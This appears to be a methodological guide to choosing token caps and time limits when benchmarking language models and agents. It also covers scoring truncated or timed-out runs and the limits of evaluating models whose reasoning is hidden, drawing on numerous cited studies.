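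The median response length is a poor guide to setting the cap. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a preregistered reproduction study, ran Qwen2.5-7B on all 500 MATH-500 problems at four caps. The cut-off rate was 45.0% at 512 tokens, 36.0% at 600, 3.2% at 1,280 and 0.4% at 4,096. The median length stayed between 470 and 472 tokens at the three lower caps, even though the lowest cut off nearly half the responses.

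Small pilots tend to miss the longest responses. The same study began with a pilot of 50 problems per model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the cut-off rate at 600 tokens was 30% in the pilot and 36.0% in the full set. The longest pilot response was 1,004 tokens, while the longest finished response in the full set was 2,390. A sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of the longest 2% of responses ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). If none of $n$ pilot responses hits the cap, the 95% upper bound on the true cut-off rate is about $3/n$, which is 6% for a pilot of 50 and 1% for a pilot of 300. After a small pilot, a cap of two or three times the longest pilot response is therefore sensible.

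The pilot needs a random sample of questions, including hard ones. The study ran Qwen2.5-7B twice with a 512-token cap, using a different amount of sampling randomness each time. About 225 problems overran the cap in each run, and 195 overran it in both.

The pilot's own cap also limits what an evaluator can learn from it. If 22% of responses hit the cap, the evaluator knows the length curve up to the 78th percentile, but the 95th could be anywhere above the cap. This happened in the pilot for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the study's only reasoning model, which had 58% of its MATH-500 responses cut off at 600 tokens and 22% at 4,096. The main run still used 600 tokens, the figure that followed from the preregistered settings. The model scored 34.0% on GSM8K, far below its usual level on grade-school arithmetic, which the study attributes to the cap. The experiment the study was reproducing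 had used 512 tokens and did not report a cut-off rate.

### Sweeping the cap

The evaluator then scores the models at several caps, perhaps doubling the cap each time, until neither the scores nor the models' ranking changes. Since a model normally can't see its cap, the evaluator needs to run each model only once, at the highest cap, and can then cut the saved output at each lower cap and score it again.

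Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *GVS5H*, a study of whether models write better code when several copies share the work. They ran Qwen3.8-27B with a cap of 250,000 tokens and then cut its responses to 128,000, the cap for the other models. They counted tokens with the model's own tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), cut the reasoning trace and answer as one continuous text, and reran the answer extractor on what was left.

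Replaying also removes the noise between runs. Nie and colleagues saw a difference of almost ten points between two supposedly identical runs. If the provider hides the reasoning trace, evaluators can still work out the within-budget score from total token counts, because a response that used 20,000 tokens would not have finished under a cap of 16,000. The method fails if the model is given its budget, as with Anthropic's optional task budgets, because it may then adjust its token use to fit.

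The evaluator should watch the cut-off rate as well as the score. In the entropy study, raising the cap from 600 to 1,280 tokens reduced Qwen2.5-7B's cut-off rate from 36.0% to 3.2%, but accuracy was 50.5% at both caps. The study had the model continue five times from the last recorded step and graded the majority answer instead of the original response. This probably recovered answers from many of the cut-off responses. With ordinary grading, accuracy would probably have risen with the cap.

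There is also a simple test of whether a higher cap could change the order. If cut-off responses count as failures, a higher cap can raise a model's score by at most its cut-off rate. Suppose Model A leads Model B by 5 points. If 2% of B's responses hit the cap, no higher cap can put B ahead. If 10% do, the sweep should continue. (This holds exactly for replayed responses, while fresh runs add noise.)

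### The minimum sufficient budget

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, propose a definition of "high enough". Let $A(b)$ be the accuracy with a budget of $b$ tokens. The minimum sufficient budget is the smallest one that reaches 95% of the uncapped accuracy and stays there at every higher budget:

$$B^* = \min\{b : A(b') \ge 0.95\,A_{\text{uncapped}} \text{ for all } b' \ge b\}.$$

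The condition on higher budgets prevents one lucky result at a low budget from counting.

The measurements of $B^*$ for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 200 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-500 and past AIME competitions. The budgets doubled from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and "uncapped" meant a limit of 10,000. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, $B^*$ was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. The MATH-500 estimate is very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval spans the whole tested range.

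This evidence does not justify a token cap of 256, because the budget applied only to the reasoning trace. When the trace reached the budget, the software made the model close it and write an answer. The model had plenty of tokens left and may have continued its working in the answer. An ordinary cap limits the whole response, including the answer. The entropy study found that a cap of 600 tokens cuts off more than half of the same model's responses on MATH-500.

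AIME had no minimum sufficient budget. Of the 200 responses, 113 finished, and 96.5% of these were right. The other 87 were still running at 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5% of them were right. Oladri and colleagues argue that these 87 lower accuracy at every budget, so it never stabilises. But they also lower the uncapped accuracy, which was 59.5%, so a budget needs only 56.5% accuracy to reach 95% of it. A likelier explanation is that no budget between 4,096 and 10,000 tokens was tested. The finished responses averaged about 4,100 tokens, so many of them needed more than 4,096. Tests at 6,000 and 8,000 tokens might well have identified a minimum sufficient budget.

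The paper concludes that more tokens would not help the 87 unfinished responses. That is plausible for responses stuck in loops, but its tests did not go above 10,000 tokens. The model was also set to always choose the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition.

The 95% threshold is too loose for comparing similar models. A model with 90% uncapped accuracy could lose 4.5 points and still meet it, and a loss that large could easily change its rank.

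### Caps that proved too small

Even a very high cap can affect the results. Gao and colleagues gave each model five attempts at 100 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. These are the results for single attempts, without the shared-work system:

| Model | Cap | Responses that hit the cap | Score | Score if responses without code are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 128,000 | 0.6% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
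| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 128,000 | 2.2% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 128,000 | 10.2% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 128,000 | 0% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 128,000 | 0% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 128,000 | 30.0% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 250,000 | 24.8% | 70.0% | 73.1% |

Increasing the cap from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 3.2 points. Of the 150 responses that had reached the lower cap, only 26 finished under the higher one. Eight responses became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing any code, and one of them repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. Many other responses reached the cap after writing a complete solution, which the extractor could still find, so truncation lowered the score less than the cut-off rate suggests.

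GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over Qwen3.8-27B shrank from 3.6 points at the lower cap to 0.4 at the higher one. Dropping the responses without code would put Qwen ahead at either cap. The higher cap is close to the limit of Qwen's context window, so raising it further can't settle which model ranks higher. It would be fair to call the two models tied and report how often Qwen's responses were cut off alongside its score.

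A cap can also distort individual results while leaving the overall conclusion intact. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many identical items, such as a row of the letter "a", a model can count before it usually gets the total wrong. They compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the median difference in capacity was zero items. But in sixteen of the pairs, the reasoning runs ran out of tokens, so the capacity measured with reasoning was only a lower bound.

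Dai and Fan repeated those sixteen runs with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Six now ended in wrong answers, which gave exact measurements. Eight ran out of tokens again and two reached the end of the test without a clear limit, so ten results remained lower bounds. The median difference across all 77 pairs moved from zero to one item. The finding that reasoning rarely helps with this task still looks reasonably safe, since the median depends little on how far a few extreme values move. The results for individual models look less safe. One DeepSeek model's capacity rose from at least 28 items to at least 84, compared with 15 with reasoning off.

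### One cap for all models or one for each

A single cap gives every model the same token allowance. This is the right choice when the product will have that limit, and it favours concise models. The cost of running the models can still differ under the same cap. One attempt at all 100 programming problems cost $18.95 with Qwen3.8-27B and $0.41 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The models may also fit different amounts of text within the cap, since they divide text into tokens differently.

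If each model has a cap fitted to its own response lengths, few responses are cut off and the scores are closer to what they would be without a cap. However, this favours wordy models by allowing them more computation. The evaluator should publish the number of tokens each model used, and should choose the caps from the response lengths in the pilot, never from the scores. Choosing by score would let the evaluator give each model the cap that suits it best.

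Mixing the two approaches can produce a misleading comparison. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained to reason more briefly with much larger ones, at what it describes as a matched budget of about 2,000 tokens. The trained version of Qwen-8B scored 62.7% across four mathematics benchmarks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.4%. On AIME, Gemini scored 10.0% and averaged 2,020 tokens per response. Kimi scored zero and averaged exactly 2,048, which suggests that every response was cut off at that length.

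Zeng and colleagues' own models had a cap of 8,192 tokens. The comparison therefore matched the average output lengths but not the caps. It shows that the small model does well with few tokens, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

In many evaluations, the evaluator can use a single generous cap by fitting a cap to each model and giving every model the highest one. Models that finish early don't use the extra allowance, so the only added cost comes from responses that run on or get stuck in loops. This doesn't work when a provider's maximum is lower than another model needs, or when the longest responses cost too much. In those cases, the evaluator can publish each model's score at several caps so readers can pick the cap that matches their use.

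### Randomising the cap

An evaluator who doesn't have the budget to run every question at the highest cap can assign caps at random, for example by dividing 1,000 questions equally among caps of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Because the assignment is random, any difference in scores beyond sampling error comes from the cap. Giving harder questions higher caps would mix the effect of the cap with the effect of difficulty.

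The evaluator can also rescore each response as if it had been cut off at any cap below its own. The score at 8,000 tokens then uses all 1,000 questions, the score at 16,000 uses 750, the score at 32,000 uses 500 and the score at 64,000 uses 250. With 250 questions and accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.9 points, which is small enough to detect a large effect of the cap but too large to separate two models with close scores. Each question should have the same cap for every model so that all models are tested under the same conditions. The evaluator can later use the random caps as an instrument, a source of variation that helps to correct for selection bias.

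### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public argument in 2025 was partly about whether a token cap had caused models to fail. In June, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. Its best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.

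Apple's researchers asked for the complete list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell close to zero at around eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

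Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment had confused reasoning with output length. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves soon outgrows the cap:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of a 64,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
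| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles Apple had scored the models as failing were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and there is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three.

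The criticism of River Crossing was correct, but the argument about Hanoi was much weaker. In the first version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models do not do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation, along with a mistake in the number of tokens per move, and the limit rose to 12 or 13 disks (by the table above, 13 would not fit). In the revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and argues instead that they choose to stop early, citing a response posted on Twitter.

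The program test also measures a different skill. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can write the program from memory and still make mistakes when it carries out hundreds of moves itself.

Apple's researchers answered in a revised version of their paper. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. The output limit could not have caused errors so early. A decision to shorten the answer doesn't explain them well either, since a shortened list would stop early but its moves could still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

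Two later experiments kept the answers short enough that the limit could not matter. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request continuing from the last position. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. On River Crossing, however, larger puzzles were not always harder. The same model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat was large enough, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

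In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models for complete Tower of Hanoi solutions with a cap of 30,000 tokens. No response hit the cap, but the success rate fell close to zero by eight disks. They then had the models make one move at a time in a program that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. Performance got worse, and the models often kept returning to the same positions. The first test is more relevant here because the second apparently used the models without reasoning traces, and Su and colleagues ran each setting only once.

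These results make it very unlikely that the token cap caused the failures at around eight disks. The cap did make the results above 12 disks meaningless, as Lawsen said. Apple could have avoided that part of the dispute by calculating the length of the shortest correct answer before choosing the puzzle sizes. The experiments did not settle whether the remaining failures show a fundamental limit in reasoning or only that the models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures.

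## Setting time limits for agents

A token cap allows a model the same amount of text regardless of server speed. Agents usually have a wall-clock limit too, because they run programs and wait for websites, and one stuck command could otherwise hold up an evaluation for days. The clock runs while the model writes, while its request waits in the provider's queue, while a command executes, and during any delay in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Heavy server load can therefore make an agent time out on a task it would otherwise finish.

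### What the clock measures

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien et al., 2026) gave nine models ten minutes per case to decide whether a known flaw in a software library affects a program that uses the library. Each model attempted 75 cases three times. Only 1.8% of the runs timed out, but MiniMax-M2.7 accounted for 27 of the 36 timeouts and Kimi K2.6 for seven. Shi and colleagues inspected these runs and found that Kimi mostly ran out of time during long analyses of large programs, while MiniMax mostly ran out because its API responded slowly.

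The running times fit that explanation. MiniMax's median run took 91 seconds, the second shortest of the nine models, yet 12% of its runs hit the ten-minute limit. It also used fewer than half as many tokens per case as Kimi.

VEX-Bench counts a timeout as a failure, which left MiniMax-M2.7 with the lowest accuracy of the nine models (71.1%) on whether the program is affected. Among the runs that finished, its accuracy was about 81%, compared with 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores based only on finished runs are usually too high, but probably less so here, since a slow server has little to do with whether the model would have answered correctly. Shi and colleagues called every model through Microsoft's Azure service, so the 71.1% describes MiniMax-M2.7 on Azure at that time. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware could get a quite different result.

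Which model a tight limit hurts more can depend on whether the limit is on time or tokens. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks such as animating a 3D character or parsing company accounts. On one set of 55 tasks, Anthropic's harness Claude Code used 79 hours and 119 million tokens in total with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 15 hours and 204 million tokens with Opus 4.7. A tight time limit would therefore have hurt Opus 4.8 more than Opus 4.7, but a tight token budget would have hurt it less.

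The evaluator's set-up also matters. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with a two-hour limit per task. Tools took up less than 5% of the running time, so the limit mainly measured how fast the servers produced text. Zhou and colleagues ran up to 30 tasks at once on the same servers, which normally slows each task down.

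They also stopped agents after 250 steps, where a step is one action by the model and the tool's reply. Server speed doesn't affect a step limit, but a one-line command counts the same as a long script, so the limit penalises agents that work in small steps. The Qwen models in the study needed many more steps than GLM-4.7-Flash, even though some of them solved more tasks.

Researchers may also leave slow models out of a study altogether. Zhou and colleagues excluded the DeepSeek models because pilot runs took too long for their budget. The final ranking doesn't show how those models would have done.

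### Rules for scoring a timed-out run

A chatbot that hits its token cap often leaves no answer, but an agent stopped at its limit leaves files that may already contain a correct solution. Benchmarks differ in how they handle these files.

Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, runs its tests on whatever state the agent leaves. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark in which 11.8% of graded runs that timed out passed. In those runs, the agent had solved the task but was still working when time ran out, perhaps checking its solution.

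Pinchuk (2026) takes the opposite approach in *TML-bench*, where agents build predictive models from tables of data. A late run counts as a timeout even if a valid submission exists. The reported score is the median of the first five successful runs, so it is a finished-only score, and timeouts lower only a separate success rate. Pinchuk also reports only models with five successes in each of the twelve combinations of task and time limit, so the ranking omits the least reliable models.

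| Benchmark | Limit | Treatment of a timed-out run |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Set for each task | Tests run on the state the agent left |
| Agents' Last Exam | 5 hours | Normal scoring of any files in the output folder |
| VEX-Bench | 10 minutes | Failure |
| SWE-bench Verified, as run by Zhou and colleagues | 2 hours or 250 steps | Unresolved |
| TML-Bench | 4, 10 or 20 minutes | Timeout, even with a valid submission; left out of the median score |

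The rule for scoring timeouts can by itself change which agent ranks higher. In an invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A, the slower one, finishes 60 tasks and gets 48 of them right. It times out on the other 40 but leaves a correct solution in 5 of them. Agent B finishes 95 tasks, gets 50 right and leaves nothing usable in the 5 that time out.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
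|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the state the agent left | 53% | 50% | A |
| Count every timeout as a failure | 48% | 50% | B |
| Drop timeouts | 80% | 53% | A |

Agent A passes 12.5% of the tasks it times out on, close to the Terminal-Bench average, so the example doesn't depend on an unusual agent. Scores under the first two rules differ by the timeout rate multiplied by the pass rate among timeouts. At the Terminal-Bench average, an agent that times out on 40% of tasks gains nearly five percentage points if the benchmark grades its files.

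Grading the files makes sense if a user would look at the agent's work after the deadline. If the product discards unfinished jobs, the within-budget score is the right one. Partial work can also score badly for technical reasons. In Agents' Last Exam, grading for many tasks starts with a check, such as whether the file opens, and failing it gives a score of zero. An agent stopped while saving its file could therefore lose all credit.

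### Timeouts and infrastructure faults

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired version of the benchmark, ended in a timeout. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, though each harness ran different models. For the weakest agents, such as Qwen 3.5 9B with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness, timeouts outnumbered wrong answers.

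This breakdown includes only passes, completed wrong answers and agent timeouts. Buchanan and colleagues first removed about 27% of the trials as infrastructure failures, including provider interruptions, login errors, crashes of the agent's isolated computer, and set-ups that took too long. They were right to separate these, since a login error is unrelated to an agent's ability. But 27% is a lot to drop, and the removed trials may not be a random sample. Longer runs are more likely to crash, so the removed trials may include many that would otherwise have timed out. The overall figure also does not show whether some agents lost more trials than others.

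The filter can't catch every outside cause either. A slow API like MiniMax's produces no error message, so a run it delays looks like an ordinary agent timeout. A faulty task can also cause timeouts. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark that waited for simulated events their software never triggered, so every agent timed out whatever it did.

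The same work tested nine models on Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 hard tasks, and 453 of the 1,476 runs timed out without an answer. The six lower-scoring models timed out in 36.7% of runs and the top three in 18.7%. Part of this difference may come from hosting rather than from weaker models being slower, because the top three ran on their developers' own servers while the other six went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other hosts. The timeout rate also depended on the harness. On matched tasks, it was 42% with Terminus-2 and 26% with the harnesses chosen to suit each model.

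Buchanan and colleagues tested the effect of the time limit by raising it to as much as 32 times the original. Under the original limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2. Raising the limit closed that gap and cut the gap for GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed. Codex is still the better choice for a company with a deadline, but the original scores were poor evidence that it helps a model solve harder problems.

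Few timeouts remained at the longest limit, except among the small Qwen 3.5 models. Most of the remaining failures were on tasks the agents could not solve even with the extra time. The experiment covered only some of the agents because of the cost.

### Why timed-out runs score lower

Agents' Last Exam stops each run after five hours. In the main results, 3.8% of runs reached the limit, and they had a mean score of 20.7 out of 100, against 33.2 for the rest. These are the figures for the harnesses with timeout rates of at least 2%:

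| Harness | Timeout rate | Score of timed-out runs | Score of other runs | Rise in average if the two scores were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5.7% | 21.3 | 29.3 | 0.5 |
| Cursor | 4.8% | 34.6 | 44.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Code | 4.5% | 22.0 | 40.1 | 0.8 |
| Terminus | 4.4% | 0.0 | 35.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 3.3 | 35.4 | 1.3 |
| Codex | 2.0% | 35.1 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| ForgeCode | 2.0% | 0.0 | 33.3 | 0.7 |

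The timeout rates do not rank the harnesses by speed, because OpenClaw ran at least twelve models and Codex only two.

Part of the 12.5-point difference in mean score comes from task difficulty. Hard tasks take longer, and agents do worse on them under any time limit. In the hardest of the benchmark's three tiers, 6.4% of runs timed out, about twice the rate in the other two, and the runs that ended in time averaged only 7.0. Within the tiers, timed-out runs scored between 5.7 and 9.4 points lower than the others. Averaging these differences, weighted by each tier's approximate share of the timeouts, gives about 7.6 points, so the tier alone explains roughly 40% of the original gap.

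The time limit may not explain the remaining 7.6 points either. Tasks within a tier vary in difficulty, and an agent that is stuck often keeps going until something stops it, so more time would help it little. Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern with GLM-4.7-Flash, which tended to finish the tasks it could solve and often used up its time on those it couldn't.

A small gap doesn't prove that the limit was harmless, either. Codex's timed-out runs scored almost as well as its others, but they might have scored much higher with another hour. To measure the effect of the limit, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with more time, as Buchanan and colleagues did. In this case the effect on the averages is probably small, since so few runs timed out. Even Terminus would have gained only 1.6 points if its timed-out runs had scored as well as the rest (last column of the table).

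### What larger budgets reveal

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how much measured ability depends on the budget by varying the total number of tokens an agent could use on a task, so server speed did not affect the results. On its narrow cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of these took up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with over 100 million. On public software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

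According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that extra tokens helped most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI also compared token use with the time human experts need, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. Token use rose with human time according to a power law, so a fixed budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first.

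In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget safety tests can make a capable model look harmless (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

AISI still sets a tight budget of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates one of its main measures, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 80% reliability. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the limit keeps results comparable, and without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the set, which go up to 12 hours. A fixed budget is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the trend probably understates how fast the models are improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones,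 according to The Decoder.

METR (2026) considers how to report a model's ability when its score depends on spending. Evaluators commonly report the score at its plateau, but AISI's cyber results suggest that scores can keep rising throughout any budget an evaluator can afford, which leaves no plateau to report. Another option is to report the least spending needed to reach a target score, although a model that never reaches the target then has no finite result.

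Time limits also go out of date. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a blog post by joelbkr, gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine learning papers. Human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The agents' shorter limit may have been fair in April 2025, when the best models stopped making progress after a few hours. But joelbkr argues that models a year later could have made much better use of the extra time.

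### A procedure for time limits

The evaluator should fix the limit and the grading rule before the first scored run. If the product has no deadline, a token or cost budget can serve as the main limit, with a time limit long enough to stop only runs that hang. The limit must also be high enough for an agent to complete a correct solution. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, they allowed at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and its tests needed. An agent has to find the solution first, so it will usually need much more.

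For each run, the harness should log what stopped it, how many tokens it used and which host served the model. It should also log how much of the elapsed time went to model calls, tool use and waiting. An evaluator can then tell a run like Kimi's, with many tokens and steady progress, from one like MiniMax's, with few tokens and long waits.

The evaluator can then separate agent timeouts from infrastructure faults, using criteria written down in advance and without looking at the scores. Crashes, lost connections and failed set-ups are faults, and the evaluator should rerun those runs and publish how many each agent had. Slow responses are harder to classify. One workable rule is to treat a run as faulty if the model produced text at less than half its usual speed. Someone choosing between hosted services should keep those slow runs in the results, because customers will face the same delays.

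Finally, the evaluator should rerun a random sample of the agent timeouts with a longer limit, perhaps four times the original. Some of these runs will succeed only because the agent was luckier the second time, so the evaluator should also rerun the same tasks at the original limit. Suppose the evaluator samples 120 timeouts, and 42 pass with the longer limit and 18 with the original one. The extra time accounts for 24 passes, or 20% of the sample. If a quarter of all runs timed out, the limit lowered the overall score by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 3.

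If the agent doesn't know its time limit, the evaluator can instead replay one long run, much as with a token cap. The harness saves a copy of the agent's files at regular intervals, and the evaluator grades each copy.

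## When the reasoning is hidden from the evaluator

An evaluator who has the full text of a response can truncate it at a lower token limit, search an unfinished trace for an answer, and see what the model was doing when its tokens ran out. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release that text for their reasoning models. Evaluators therefore can't see how these models use their tokens, and they miss any behaviour that appears in the trace but not in the answer.

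### What the evaluator receives

Evaluators can see the whole trace of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, for example, puts its reasoning between two markers, so a short script can separate it from the answer.

Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. A setting controls whether the reply includes the summary or an empty field, and many models default to the latter. An evaluator who finds no reasoning in a Claude reply may therefore only need to change the setting. The summary can show which approaches the model tried, but not how long the trace was or exactly where it stopped. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, warns that the billed token count will not match the visible text and that the prompt for the model that writes the summaries may change. If a behaviour becomes rarer in the summaries between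 two runs a few months apart, the cause may be a change in the summariser rather than the model.

OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens but returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form. Developers can send the encrypted reasoning back with their next request, and they can also ask for a summary. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, includes a request to GPT-5.6 Luna for a "detailed" summary.

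| What the evaluator receives | Example | What they can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | DeepSeek-R1 | Token count, stopping point, loops, answers inside the trace, behaviour described in the trace | Whether the trace mentions everything that influenced the answer |
| Summary and token count | Claude with summaries switched on | Total length, main steps of the reasoning | Exact wording, stopping point, anything the summary leaves out |
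| Token count only | OpenAI's models, if the developer doesn't request a summary | Whether reasoning used up the cap | What the model was doing |

In multi-turn conversations, hidden reasoning can also fill the context window. By default, GPT-5.6 models load the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the context, where it takes up space even though the evaluator can't see it in the transcript. The evaluator can restrict the reasoning kept in context to the current turn, and each reply includes the mode the model used.

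### What a token count can and can't show

A token count is enough to detect the most common problem, a reply that is empty because reasoning used the whole cap. But it can't show whether the model was close to an answer or stuck in a loop, so the evaluator has to rerun the question with a higher cap to see if that helps. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first testing a model.

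The reported split between reasoning and answer tokens may also be unreliable. The forum post *GPT-5 on "minimal"* describes a request with a cap of 400 tokens that returned no text and was billed for 400 reasoning tokens. The developer usually saw between 8 and 128 reasoning tokens at the minimal effort setting, and suspected that the service had withheld a partly written answer and counted it as reasoning. If so, a slightly higher cap might have been enough to get the full answer, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the text.

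Reported token totals can also be wrong. In *Gpt-5.6*, a report on the same forum, a user says that the output count for two GPT-5.6 models was about nine times the number of tokens they had generated. According to the user, these models divide their reasoning into several items, and the service adds the running total again for each one. Three items of 100 tokens would then count as 100 + 200 + 300 = 600 tokens instead of 300. An evaluator who used such counts to work out scores at lower caps would get them wrong. A response of 3,000 tokens would appear as 27,000, and the evaluator would conclude that it could not have finished under a cap of 16,000. One warning sign, which the user also saw, is a count above the cap.

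Even a correct token count may not measure all of a model's reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning without writing it out. If the reports are right, two models with the same token count could have done quite different amounts of reasoning.

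### Requested and used budgets

Many services let the developer request a reasoning budget, but the model may use much more or much less. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether longer reasoning makes models less prone to six decision biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The study sent 12,350 requests through OpenRouter, with reasoning ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens that the models used:

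| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded its reasoning-token ceiling. GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, so OpenRouter converted the ceiling into one, and all three positive ceilings produced nearly the same amount of reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, nothing enforced the ceiling. When it was 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it, and both models reasoned even when the request specified no reasoning.

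Kraishan therefore analysed bias as a function of the number of tokens each model reported using, rather than the requested ceiling. GPT-5.1's highest ceiling was eight times its lowest positive one, but the model used only two more tokens at the highest setting.

No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens, but the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. Raising the ceiling from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased R1's average token use by only 4%, and no model averaged more than 3,440 tokens on any version of a question, so the study can't show whether 8,000 tokens of reasoning would help. The experimenter also doesn't assign the number of tokens used. A model may think longer when it is already struggling, which can make long reasoning look less useful than it is. Kraishan fitted a separate trend for each question, which rules out differences in difficulty between questions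 as a cause, but not differences between attempts at the same question.

After long reasoning traces cut off answers in a pilot, Kraishan reserved a fixed number of tokens in the cap for the answer, on top of the reasoning ceiling. When nothing enforces that ceiling, the reserve also has to cover any reasoning that runs past it.

Claude models may also leave part of their thinking budget unused, especially above 32,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*. With Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, developers choose an effort level instead of a budget, and the model may skip reasoning on simple questions at the medium and low levels. A test at low effort can therefore mix answers with and without reasoning, with more reasoning on the hard questions.

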